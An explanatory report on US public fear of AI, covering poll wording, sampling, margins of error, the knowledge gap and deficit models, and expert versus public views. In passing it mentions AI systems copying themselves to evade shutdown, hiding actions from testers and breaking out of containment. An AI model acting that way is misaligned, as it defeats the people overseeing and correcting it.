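# Public fear of AI and the gap between informed and uninformed people about its risks

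## What counts as fear of AI and as being informed about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that used to need a human mind, such as writing, translating, recognising faces or carrying out a long task on a computer. Many people are uneasy about it, and specialists often see its future differently from everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a collection of data on the field, describes wide gaps between experts and the general public on employment, the economy and health care. Governments, schools, AI companies and campaign groups all try to inform the public about the risks, some hoping to calm people and others to alarm them. Judging their work requires defining "fear" and "informed" first, because each word covers several things, and a person can have one without the others.

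### The harms people have in mind

Job loss is the clearest case, such as when a company replaces the staff who answer its phones with a chatbot, a program that holds a conversation. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, found in June that 71 percent of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

Others fear what people will do with AI. For example, a fraudster can copy a daughter's voice from a video and phone her father to ask for money. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents (programs that act on their own) harming it. About half chose humans and a third chose agents.

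Fear of AI includes the worry that it will erode human abilities and connections. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, this was the most common reason people gave, in their own words, for rating the risks to society as high. One schoolteacher who gave this reason feared that children would no longer develop their own curiosity and problem-solving skills.

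People use "loss of control" more loosely. One man told Pew that society would be too slow to regulate a technology that moves faster than anyone can plan for. AI researchers who use the phrase often mean something stronger, such as a system that pursues aims its makers never intended and copies itself to other computers when they try to switch it off. The most extreme category is extinction risk, which some writers call existential risk. It is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Writers often contrast it with near-term harms, such as job loss, fraud, surveillance and harm to children, which are already happening or which people expect soon.

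These categories of risk overlap. A forged video is misuse if a criminal made it, but even one made without harmful intent makes it harder to tell what is real. The groups of people who worry about the near term and the long term also overlap. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the polling centre AP-NORC, reports that eight in ten Americans want their government to prioritise protecting workers and eight in ten want it to prioritise keeping AI under human control, so most must want both.

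### Fear, concern, perceived risk and salience

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38 percent of respondents said they were "very concerned" that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The interviewer now has a report of concern, meaning how worried Ruth says she is. Fear is an unpleasant emotion that a threat arouses. Ruth may feel that too, and may sleep badly and switch off the news when AI comes up. Or she may have answered without feeling afraid, as she might answer a question about asteroids. The pollster records the same two words either way. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question doesn't mention fear, so a headline writer who presents the result as the share of Americans who fear AI is claiming more than the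 respondents said.

Perceived risk is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Ruth may put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a hundred and still call herself very concerned, because everyone she knows would die. Her brother may be nearly certain that AI will take his warehouse job but call himself not so concerned, because he expects to find another within a month. Neither answer shows how likely or how severe the person thinks the harm is.

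Five weeks after the phone call, Ruth votes in the midterm elections. She thinks about her rent and her health insurance but not about AI, because AI has low salience for her, meaning that it ranks low among all public problems. Many other voters also rank it low. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July to name the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, AI was not among the answers that reached 4 percent. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May, likely voters in contested districts picked a single top priority from a list, and 1 percent picked AI.

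The form of the question matters a good deal when measuring concern about AI. An AP-NORC survey in October counted every issue that people named as among the most important for their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35 percent included AI, compared with 85 percent for the economy. Someone in that 35 percent could, without contradicting herself, agree that AI matters when asked about it but think about rent when no one brings it up.

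AI can also be a salient issue for people who don't fear extinction. Ruth's neighbour has never thought about human extinction, but a company wants to build a data centre, a warehouse full of the computers that run AI, at the end of his road. He may well vote on that. EconoTimes reported that 72 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community.

### Three ways of being informed

"Informed" can also mean several things. A person can know how AI works, for example that a chatbot composes its answers from patterns it learned in training on huge amounts of text. They can know the arguments about its risks, including why some researchers expect capable systems to escape control and why others think this far-fetched. They can also have experience using or building it.

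An accountant who has used a chatbot every working day for two years might know which tasks it does well and have learned to check its sums. That experience makes her better informed than most people. But she might also believe that the chatbot looks up each answer in a database that someone at the company has checked, and she might never have come across an argument about losing control of AI. She would rank near the top in a survey that counts frequent users as "informed", but near the bottom on a test of how AI works. Researchers often use the term AI literacy for knowledge and skill in understanding and using AI. They measure it sometimes with a test and sometimes by asking people to rate themselves, in which case the accountant would probably rate herself highly.

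Researchers studying public knowledge of science in general had the same problem decades ago. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential 1983 definition by the political scientist Jon Miller, who divided scientific literacy into understanding basic words and facts, how science proceeds, and policy issues related to science. The first and third parts roughly match knowing how AI works and knowing the arguments about it. Miller didn't include hands-on experience, presumably because few adults did laboratory work, whereas anyone with a phone can now use AI. By his standard most US adults were scientifically illiterate, and many scientists concluded that the public needed more teaching.

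### Why news reaches some people faster

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. As the mass media bring more information into a society, people of higher social status, which the researchers measured by education, tend to acquire it faster than people of lower status, so the difference in knowledge between them grows. This gap can widen even if less educated people also learn.

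They offered five reasons, which can be illustrated with a newspaper report that an AI system hid its actions from the people testing it. A reader with more schooling usually reads better and takes in more of the text. She is also more likely to know something about the subject, so she can connect the new fact to what she knows. She knows more people who will discuss it with her. She seeks out such articles, and like everyone else she remembers best what fits her existing beliefs. The last reason is the media themselves. In 1970 science news appeared mostly in print, which editors aimed at educated readers, and they tended to drop a topic once it stopped being new rather than repeat it until everybody had the message, as advertisers do.

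The most striking evidence came from polls that asked Americans whether they expected people to reach the Moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share expecting this rose from under 20 percent to over 80 percent among the college-educated. Among people with only a grade-school education, it had reached 38 percent by 1965. Tichenor and colleagues named several weaknesses in the comparison. Nobody had measured how much coverage each group saw, schooling changed over those 16 years, and the 1954 poll asked about the next 50 years while the others asked about the next 20.

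A newspaper strike in 1959 made it possible to test whether taking news away narrows the gap, as it should if news widens it. After a week without papers, college-educated people in the strike town scored 0.44 points higher than high-school-educated people on an 11-question test of current events. The difference was 1.08 points in a nearby town that still had its paper. However, the towns differed in size, industry and wealth, and nobody had tested the residents before the strike.

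The researchers also ran a field experiment in Minneapolis and St. Paul. They gave 600 randomly selected people two science articles each and had the scientists quoted in the articles judge how accurately readers recalled what they had read. Education correlated more strongly with better understanding when the topic had already been on front pages. This held in all four comparisons, but the differences were modest. The differences for the first article people read were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could have produced them.

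All this concerned general news, mostly in print. Tichenor and colleagues did not expect the pattern to hold for subjects with their own special audience, such as gardening or share prices. They also thought television might even out knowledge, since watching it depended less on education. Gaps can also close when a topic receives heavy coverage for a long time, though few topics do. After the Moon landing of 1969, practically everybody knew that people could get there.

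### The deficit model

The knowledge gap hypothesis describes who learns but not how learning affects their opinions. Many scientists have believed that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, and that more information would lead it to agree. Critics call this the deficit model. Simis and colleagues sum it up with a phrase from the literature, "To know science is to love it", and point out that it assumes everyone who receives the same facts will interpret them in the same way.

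People apply the model to AI in two opposite ways, in each case assuming that an informed public would agree with them. An engineer at an AI company may think that people would relax if they understood the technology, while a campaigner may think that understanding it would terrify them.

One objection is that people rarely reason from facts alone. They have little time and many subjects to judge, so they rely on mental shortcuts, their values and whom they trust. Simis and colleagues accept that knowledge can shift attitudes, but found that in earlier studies it often mattered less than trust. The usual example is sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident had contaminated the hills. Officials first told the farmers that restrictions on selling their animals would last a few weeks, but the restrictions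 lasted for years. Real Good Center's *Why your science communication isn't landing* describes farmers who understood the science but rejected the advice because they had good reasons to distrust the institutions giving it.

The farmers also knew things that the scientists did not, such as how sheep graze on those hills. *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (Nerlich, 2017) reports a complaint along these lines from the communication researcher Dietram Scheufele, that the deficit model treats experts as the only people with anything to teach. People may also disagree because their values differ. Two people may agree on how many jobs AI will destroy but disagree about whether cheaper services are worth the losses, and learning more facts would not settle the matter.

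People still use the model, partly because it is convenient for policy to have one remedy for everybody. When Simis and colleagues surveyed scientists at a large US university about nanotechnology, those with a higher opinion of the social sciences were less likely to accept the model. The researchers would like scientists to take communication courses, and they acknowledge the irony that this proposal also relies on information to change minds.

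Critics of the deficit model can also overstate their case. In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, Besley and Yeo argue that the evidence shows only a weak link between textbook knowledge and favourable attitudes to science. Other information, such as what the risks and benefits are, what other people do, what one can do oneself and who deserves trust, can change beliefs and feelings, even when the communication is one-way. Their reading seems fairer. Knowing how a chatbot works may do little to change a person's view of AI, but that does not mean telling people about voice fraud is a waste of time.

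### Why there is no agreed answer key

Measuring a knowledge deficit requires knowing the right answers. Tichenor and colleagues counted belief in a Moon landing as a sign of knowledge in their analysis of polls, and by 1970 that was hard to dispute. But in 1949, more than four in five college-educated Americans did not expect a landing within 20 years, and it would be odd to call them ignorant for making a forecast that turned out wrong.

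Much of what people dispute about AI is still unsettled. Some questions already have answers. Criminals can clone a voice, and chatbots do state falsehoods with confidence. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are forecasts of an event with no earlier cases to count. Deciding how much delay in useful technology a given reduction in risk would justify is partly a question of values.

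Because experts disagree about AI, they also disagree about how the public should feel about it. Some think the public is far too calm. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, dismissed such fears as greatly overblown. Others think the public is being led to fear the wrong thing. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued that same year that talk of future superintelligence drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. A fair test can therefore check whether Ruth knows what AI systems do now and whether she knows that experts are divided, but there is no basis for marking her estimate of one in a hundred as wrong.

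### What a communicator may be after

When there is no agreed set of correct answers, "informing the public" can mean different aims. A science teacher may want people to have accurate beliefs, while a campaign group may want them to support a policy, such as a law that makes AI companies meet independent safety standards. A bank may want people to take useful action, such as agreeing on a family password to use when a relative phones for money. A counsellor with a frightened teenager may want to reduce the teenager's distress. One message sometimes serves two of these aims, as the advice about passwords probably does, since a password protects the family and lets them worry less.

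However, accurate information about AI risk can make a person less comfortable. Suppose Ruth's brother is sure that extinction by AI happens only in films and that no serious researcher worries about it. A truthful leaflet tells him that Hinton and Bengio do worry about it and that LeCun does not. He now understands the field better, so the teacher would call the leaflet a success. But he also lies awake that night, with nothing useful to do about the risk, so the counsellor would not have given it to him.

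## Measuring how afraid the public is

Most of the evidence on how worried the public is about AI comes from polls, and small changes in wording can shift the results a good deal. To address this, Roser (2026), the founder of the statistics website Our World in Data, compared five recent surveys of US adults in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The surveys came from Pew, Quinnipiac, Ipsos, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Gallup with Bentley University. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the difference varied widely.

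### Who answers

Roser included only surveys with a probability sample, in which the pollster chooses people at random and people cannot sign themselves up. Quinnipiac's interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers. The other four pollsters used online panels, groups of people who answer surveys regularly. They recruited panel members at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses.

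*Methodology* (Park, 2026) describes how Pew conducted a survey on AI from 12 to 18 October 2026. To recruit its panel, Pew draws households at random from the postal service's list of addresses and sends each one a letter with a small reward. The adult with the next birthday takes part, which stops the keenest member of the household from volunteering. For the October survey, Pew invited 5,959 panel members, and 5,273 of them (88 percent) answered. It invited extra young adults and Asian adults to measure their views more precisely, then gave each of their answers less weight in the totals.

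The 88 percent leaves out the many households that ignore the letter and the members who later leave the panel. The response rate is 3 percent when they are all included. Pew's margin of error of 1.5 points covers random sampling error, but not the chance that the people who answer differ from those who don't. Weighting can correct for known differences such as age but not for every difference, and people who reply to pollsters may well trust institutions more than their neighbours do.

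Still, opt-in panels have a worse problem than randomly selected ones, because anyone can sign up, often for small rewards, and some members click through the questions without reading them. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

Careless answers distort rare opinions most. Suppose one respondent in ten picks "agree" or "disagree" at random. An opinion nobody holds will then appear to have 5 percent support, while an opinion half the public holds will still come out at about half. An opt-in poll is therefore a poor guide to how many people are certain that AI will kill everyone, but it may be a fair guide to whether most people want AI to slow down. It can also track change, because if the same kind of person is over-represented every month, the error largely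 cancels out when months are compared. This matters for YouGov, a polling company that often asks its opt-in panel about AI.

### What the question lets people answer

Pew's question about concern and excitement includes a middle answer for people who feel both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle answer, and 9 percent of their respondents chose the positive one.

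The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 asked, without offering a middle option, whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and 34 percent chose good while 55 percent chose harm. The 9 percent figure comes from a question about feelings rather than effects, but much of the difference between 9 and 34 percent probably comes from people with mixed views who had to choose good or harm in the Quinnipiac poll. Both surveys are sound, so an AI company could accurately quote the 34 percent and a campaign group the 9 percent.

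Offering "don't know" as an answer has a similar effect. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 36 percent of US adult citizens thought the drawbacks of AI for society outweighed the benefits, and 25 percent thought the reverse. Of the rest, 20 percent called them about equal and 19 percent said they didn't know.

Comparing results from different pollsters can therefore show trends that never happened. Three pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was developing too fast. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and reported their answers on the pace of AI in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked in May, and AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September (reported by Labow).

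| Pollster and month in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Comparing a pollster's results with its own earlier ones is a much safer way to tell whether opinion has changed than comparing different pollsters. The spring jump and autumn fall in the first column may not reflect a real change in worry about the pace of AI. Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, and among the rest 75 percent said "too fast". The three pollsters also recruit people differently.

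All these figures measure prompted concern. The pollster brings up AI, describes a worry and asks how strongly people share it. Someone who has never thought about the matter can easily answer "somewhat concerned". In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned. "Could" and "potentially" both make it easier to express concern. Roser takes the answer to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is reasonable if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but the poll didn't ask how likely people thought it was.

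Far fewer people mention AI unprompted. In the July poll, fewer than 4 percent did. Public demand for action on extinction risk is therefore probably lower than the 73 percent figure suggests.

### What people worry about

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, people ranked two worries about AI. Humans misusing it came first for 52 percent, and AI agents acting on their own came first for 33 percent. A person can be very concerned about both, so this ranking is compatible with 73 percent being concerned about human survival. Some of the 52 percent may also fear extinction through misuse, for instance if someone used AI to design a disease.

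Concern about jobs is growing. In June, 71 percent of Americans expected fewer jobs within 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, according to McClain and Park. Gallup (2026) asked about the next 10 years and found a rise from 73 to 79 percent in one year.

More people expect AI to reduce job opportunities in general than worry about losing their own job. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 70 percent thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier. Almost half of employed people weren't concerned at all.

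One person can hold several of these worries at once. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He also brought up *Terminator*, the film in which robots try to wipe out humanity.

Some worries about AI have grown faster than others. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the environment and on schools over the next 20 years had risen sharply, driven by young adults. More people also worried that AI was moving too fast.

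CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans in a mid-September poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. In a Quinnipiac University Poll that month, 47 percent said US companies should slow down, and another 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

### How large a change has to be

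If a pollster draws two random samples from a public whose opinion hasn't changed, the results will still differ slightly. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within this distance of the true figure. Quinnipiac's March poll had 1,397 respondents, and 55 percent expected more harm than good. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 2.6 points.

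The published margin was larger, at 3.3 points, because of the design effect. When a pollster weights the answers, some people count for more than others, and the result depends more heavily on them. A simple random sample of about 880 people would have given the same margin, so weighting reduced the poll's effective sample size by more than a third.

A change between two polls is subject to the sampling error in both. The margin of error for the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so if each poll has a margin of 3.3 points, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points. A smaller change could easily be chance. Readers often compare the change with the margin of a single poll, which makes too many changes look real.

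By this test, the rise in the share answering "more harm than good" in Quinnipiac's polls, from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, was real, assuming the earlier poll was about as precise. The share expecting more good fell from 38 to 34 percent, which could be chance, but the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, which is too large a drop to be chance. So the net shift toward "more harm" came more from people without an opinion than from people who had been hopeful. Polls by Research!America, a US group that campaigns for medical research, show a similar pattern over a longer period. The group asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential and one about its risks. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2026, while the share who were unsure fell from about 16 to 9 percent.

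### Concern since 2021

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021. In the table, McClain and Park give the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
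| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Almost all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT brought chatbots into general use. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". This wording could have affected the answers a little, though probably not by 15 points.

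Overall concern has barely changed since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a change of even 8 points, assuming each group had at least 500 people in each survey and weighting reduced precision no more than it did in Quinnipiac's poll. The youngest adults used to be the least concerned and are now more often concerned than those aged 50 to 64.

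Pew's total rose by only 2 points between 2025 and 2026, while the share answering "more harm than good" in Quinnipiac's poll rose by 11 points over roughly the same period. The reason isn't clear. Perhaps people who already felt uneasy about AI became more certain that it would harm them, which would change their answer to Quinnipiac's question but not to Pew's.

### Which groups are more worried

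The March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll is useful for comparing groups because it measured both what effect people expected AI to have and how strongly they felt.

| Group | Expect more harm than good | Very concerned about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 49% | 32% |
| Women | 61% | 44% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 41% | 31% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% |
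| Independents | 58% | 42% |
| Democrats | 59% | 49% |
| Born 1997–2008 | 55% | 35% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 58% | 39% |

Women were 12 percentage points more likely than men to expect AI to do more harm than good. A gap that large between two halves of the sample is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Income mattered even more for expected harm. Among people in households with over $200,000 a year, 52 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 26 percent in households under $50,000. The share who called themselves very concerned varied little by income except in the top bracket. That group is small, so its figures are rough, but the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found the same divide over expected harm a year earlier. In a Fox News poll of voters in April 2026, 43 percent viewed AI favourably and 54 percent unfavourably, but among those in households with $100,000 or more,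 54 percent viewed it favourably. Richer people may be more positive because they expect to own or manage what AI produces, though the polls don't test this.

The two parties differ more in how strongly they feel about AI than in which way they lean. Democrats were only 7 points more likely than Republicans to expect more harm than good, a gap that could be chance in subgroups of this size, but they were 21 points more likely to be very concerned. Other surveys fit this pattern. In Pew's June survey, as Roser reports, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In YouGov's September survey, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. Whether AI is developing too fast is a question somewhere in between, and Labow reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was.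 Anyone who presents worry about AI as a Democratic cause would therefore misjudge about half of Republicans.

The results for age are less consistent. In Quinnipiac's poll, general concern hardly differed between generations, but AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60, according to Fortune. Young people did stand out on jobs in the Quinnipiac poll, with 81 percent of the youngest group expecting fewer job opportunities, compared with 57 percent of people born before 1946.

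Americans were also among the most worried people in the 25 countries where Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 2025. Half of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 percent across the countries and 16 percent in South Korea. No country had more than about three in ten people who were mainly excited, even where concern was low. Comparisons between countries are less certain than comparisons between groups within one country, because translation can change the strength of a word like "concerned" and people in some countries are more inclined to choose a middle answer.

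### Whether the warning of September 2026 changed opinion

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years building advanced AI systems there and at its rival OpenAI. He warned that the companies racing to build more capable AI "are gambling with our lives" (Hajdari, 2026). According to Forlini (2026), his post on X had over 150 million views within two days. One person can account for several of those views, but few statements about AI risk have spread so far. Lichtenberg (2026) points out that people had been making much the same warning for years without attracting that kind of attention.

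Attention to AI can surge without opinion changing. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53 percent in the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September. If the two polls were about equally precise, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 4.7 points. Opinion may still have shifted, since the results are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3, but a large rise is very unlikely.

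YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Quinnipiac, but both pollsters may be right. Someone who read Coxon's post and became afraid of extinction would have a reason to tell YouGov that the risks of AI were serious, but no new reason to think that AI would make her daily life worse, which is closer to what Quinnipiac asked. Quinnipiac's question on human survival would have been a better test, but its March poll had asked only about concern with AI in general. By coincidence, 38 percent were "very concerned" both times, but this doesn't show a flat trend because the questions were different.

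Pew's October survey supports the view that some kinds of concern grew. The February and October surveys each included more than 5,000 people, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a change of just over 2 points in the share saying "too fast". But the increase that Park reports could have happened at any time in the eight months between the surveys.

By contrast, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46 percent viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably in early October, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the 6-point fall in unfavourable views would be slightly larger than expected from chance alone, but the 4-point rise in favourable views would not. This is weak evidence that people were warming to AI, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Coxon's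 warning turned the public against it.

Even a clear jump in concern between Quinnipiac's two polls would not have shown that Coxon caused it, because the polls were six months apart and other events could have raised concern. Hajdari describes a summer in which AI systems had broken out of their makers' containment and members of Congress had begun pushing to ban superintelligent AI. To separate Coxon's effect from the effect of those events, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before and just after 8 September.

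## Comparing what experts, AI company staff and the public believe

Surveys can seem to show that the public fears extinction far more than specialists do when they ask the two groups different questions. In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans polled by Quinnipiac said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) asked researchers for the one thing that worried them most, and 3 percent named existential risk.

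The 70-point gap between the two figures is meaningless. The Americans heard a danger described and said how much it concerned them, while the researchers had to pick a single worry. A researcher who was very concerned about extinction but slightly more concerned about forged videos would not be among the 3 percent. The researchers also worked in 92 countries and answered two years earlier.

### How to compare groups fairly

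For a fair comparison, a pollster should ask both groups the same question, with the same possible answers, at about the same time. The pollster should also set a clear rule for who counts as an expert before anyone answers. An engineer at a chatbot company, a professor who studies bias in hiring software and a philosopher who writes about extinction all appear in the news as AI experts, and a pollster could get very different results by choosing one kind over another.

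Many comparisons don't ask experts and the public the same question. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 69 percent of US adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and say that the public shares some core concerns of the experts in their earlier study. But that study collected experts' views on human resilience, while the public answered a poll, so the comparison shows that both groups share a worry but not which group worries more. In 2024, Pew asked both groups how concerned they were about AI leading to less connection between people, and 57 percent of the public were extremely or very concerned, compared with 37 percent of experts.

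Choosing experts at random is also much harder than choosing adults at random, because nobody has a list of all AI experts. Researchers usually email people who have published papers, and most don't reply. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, of whom fewer than 8% started the survey and about 4% ended up in the results. Those who took part may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

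### What Pew found when it asked both groups

The most useful comparison so far is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts had all written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so this group is much broader than the people who build AI systems.

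Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population. It couldn't do the same for the experts because there are no reliable figures on who works in the field. The expert percentages therefore describe only the experts who replied.

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
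| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
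| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts and the public disagreed widely about AI's benefits and its effect on jobs in general. Their views were much closer on several harms, and experts were slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information. Only about one in ten in either group thought AI would be good for elections. Most people in both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little, and most doubted that it would regulate it effectively.

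The overall figures on jobs hide differences between occupations. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more expected fewer for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. For truck drivers, 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33 percent of the public. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, was closer to the experts on this point than to the public. Perhaps experts agree that AI will eliminate particular jobs but expect it to create others.

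Part of the disagreement was about what AI could already do. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 51 percent of experts but 19 percent of the public thought that AI would drive people around better than human drivers. A third of US adults were also unsure whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally, compared with 9 percent of experts.

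The experts also disagreed with each other. Among those at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in business. Of the male experts, 63 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of the female experts.

The sex of the experts explains only a small part of the gap Pew found between experts and the public. Men were more positive than women in both groups, and the percentages for each sex imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50 percent of the experts would have expected a positive effect, instead of 56 percent. That would still be almost three times the public's 17 percent.

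O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of 4,260 researchers. Less than 1 percent of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the British public in a 2023 government survey. But when choosing harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service. This comparison is less exact than Pew's, because the surveys took place a year apart and only 11 percent of the researchers who named a country worked in Britain. The British researchers' answers didn't differ much from the others', though.

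In work described in the same paper, Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by their views of AI. About 41 percent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, roughly twice the share of the public. Only 21 percent of the scientists were simply positive. An AI company that tells worried customers that the experts are relaxed about AI is therefore misdescribing most experts.

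The wide gaps that Stanford HAI describes in its *AI Index Report 2026* come from the same data as Pew's April 2025 report. The same people gave all of those answers in the same few months of 2024, so the two reports are not separate measurements and don't show whether the gap persisted or grew.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff what they expected from AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff from all departments.

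The groups largely agreed on what AI could do at the time but differed over how quickly it would improve. Among the adults, 39 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of staff. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, but only 5 percent of US workers thought this about their own jobs.

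A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives more detail on the method. The adults came from an opt-in panel, so they may be keener on technology than Americans in general, and the panel included no one who doesn't use the internet. Adults could answer "don't know", and between 12 and 21 percent did, depending on the question. The researchers left these answers out, but counting them would have lowered the 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

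Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, so they infer that the groups have similar theories of how the labour market works. They think the groups' expectations differ because staff have more experience of what AI can do.

The first part of this seems right. If staff believed that automation creates as many jobs as it destroys and the public didn't, the link should have been weaker among staff. The second part is plausible but harder to establish. Staff certainly get more out of the technology. Fifty-nine percent of them said a task took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 percent of adults who use AI at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by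 August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, which is far more than an accountant sees when asking a chatbot to check a spreadsheet.

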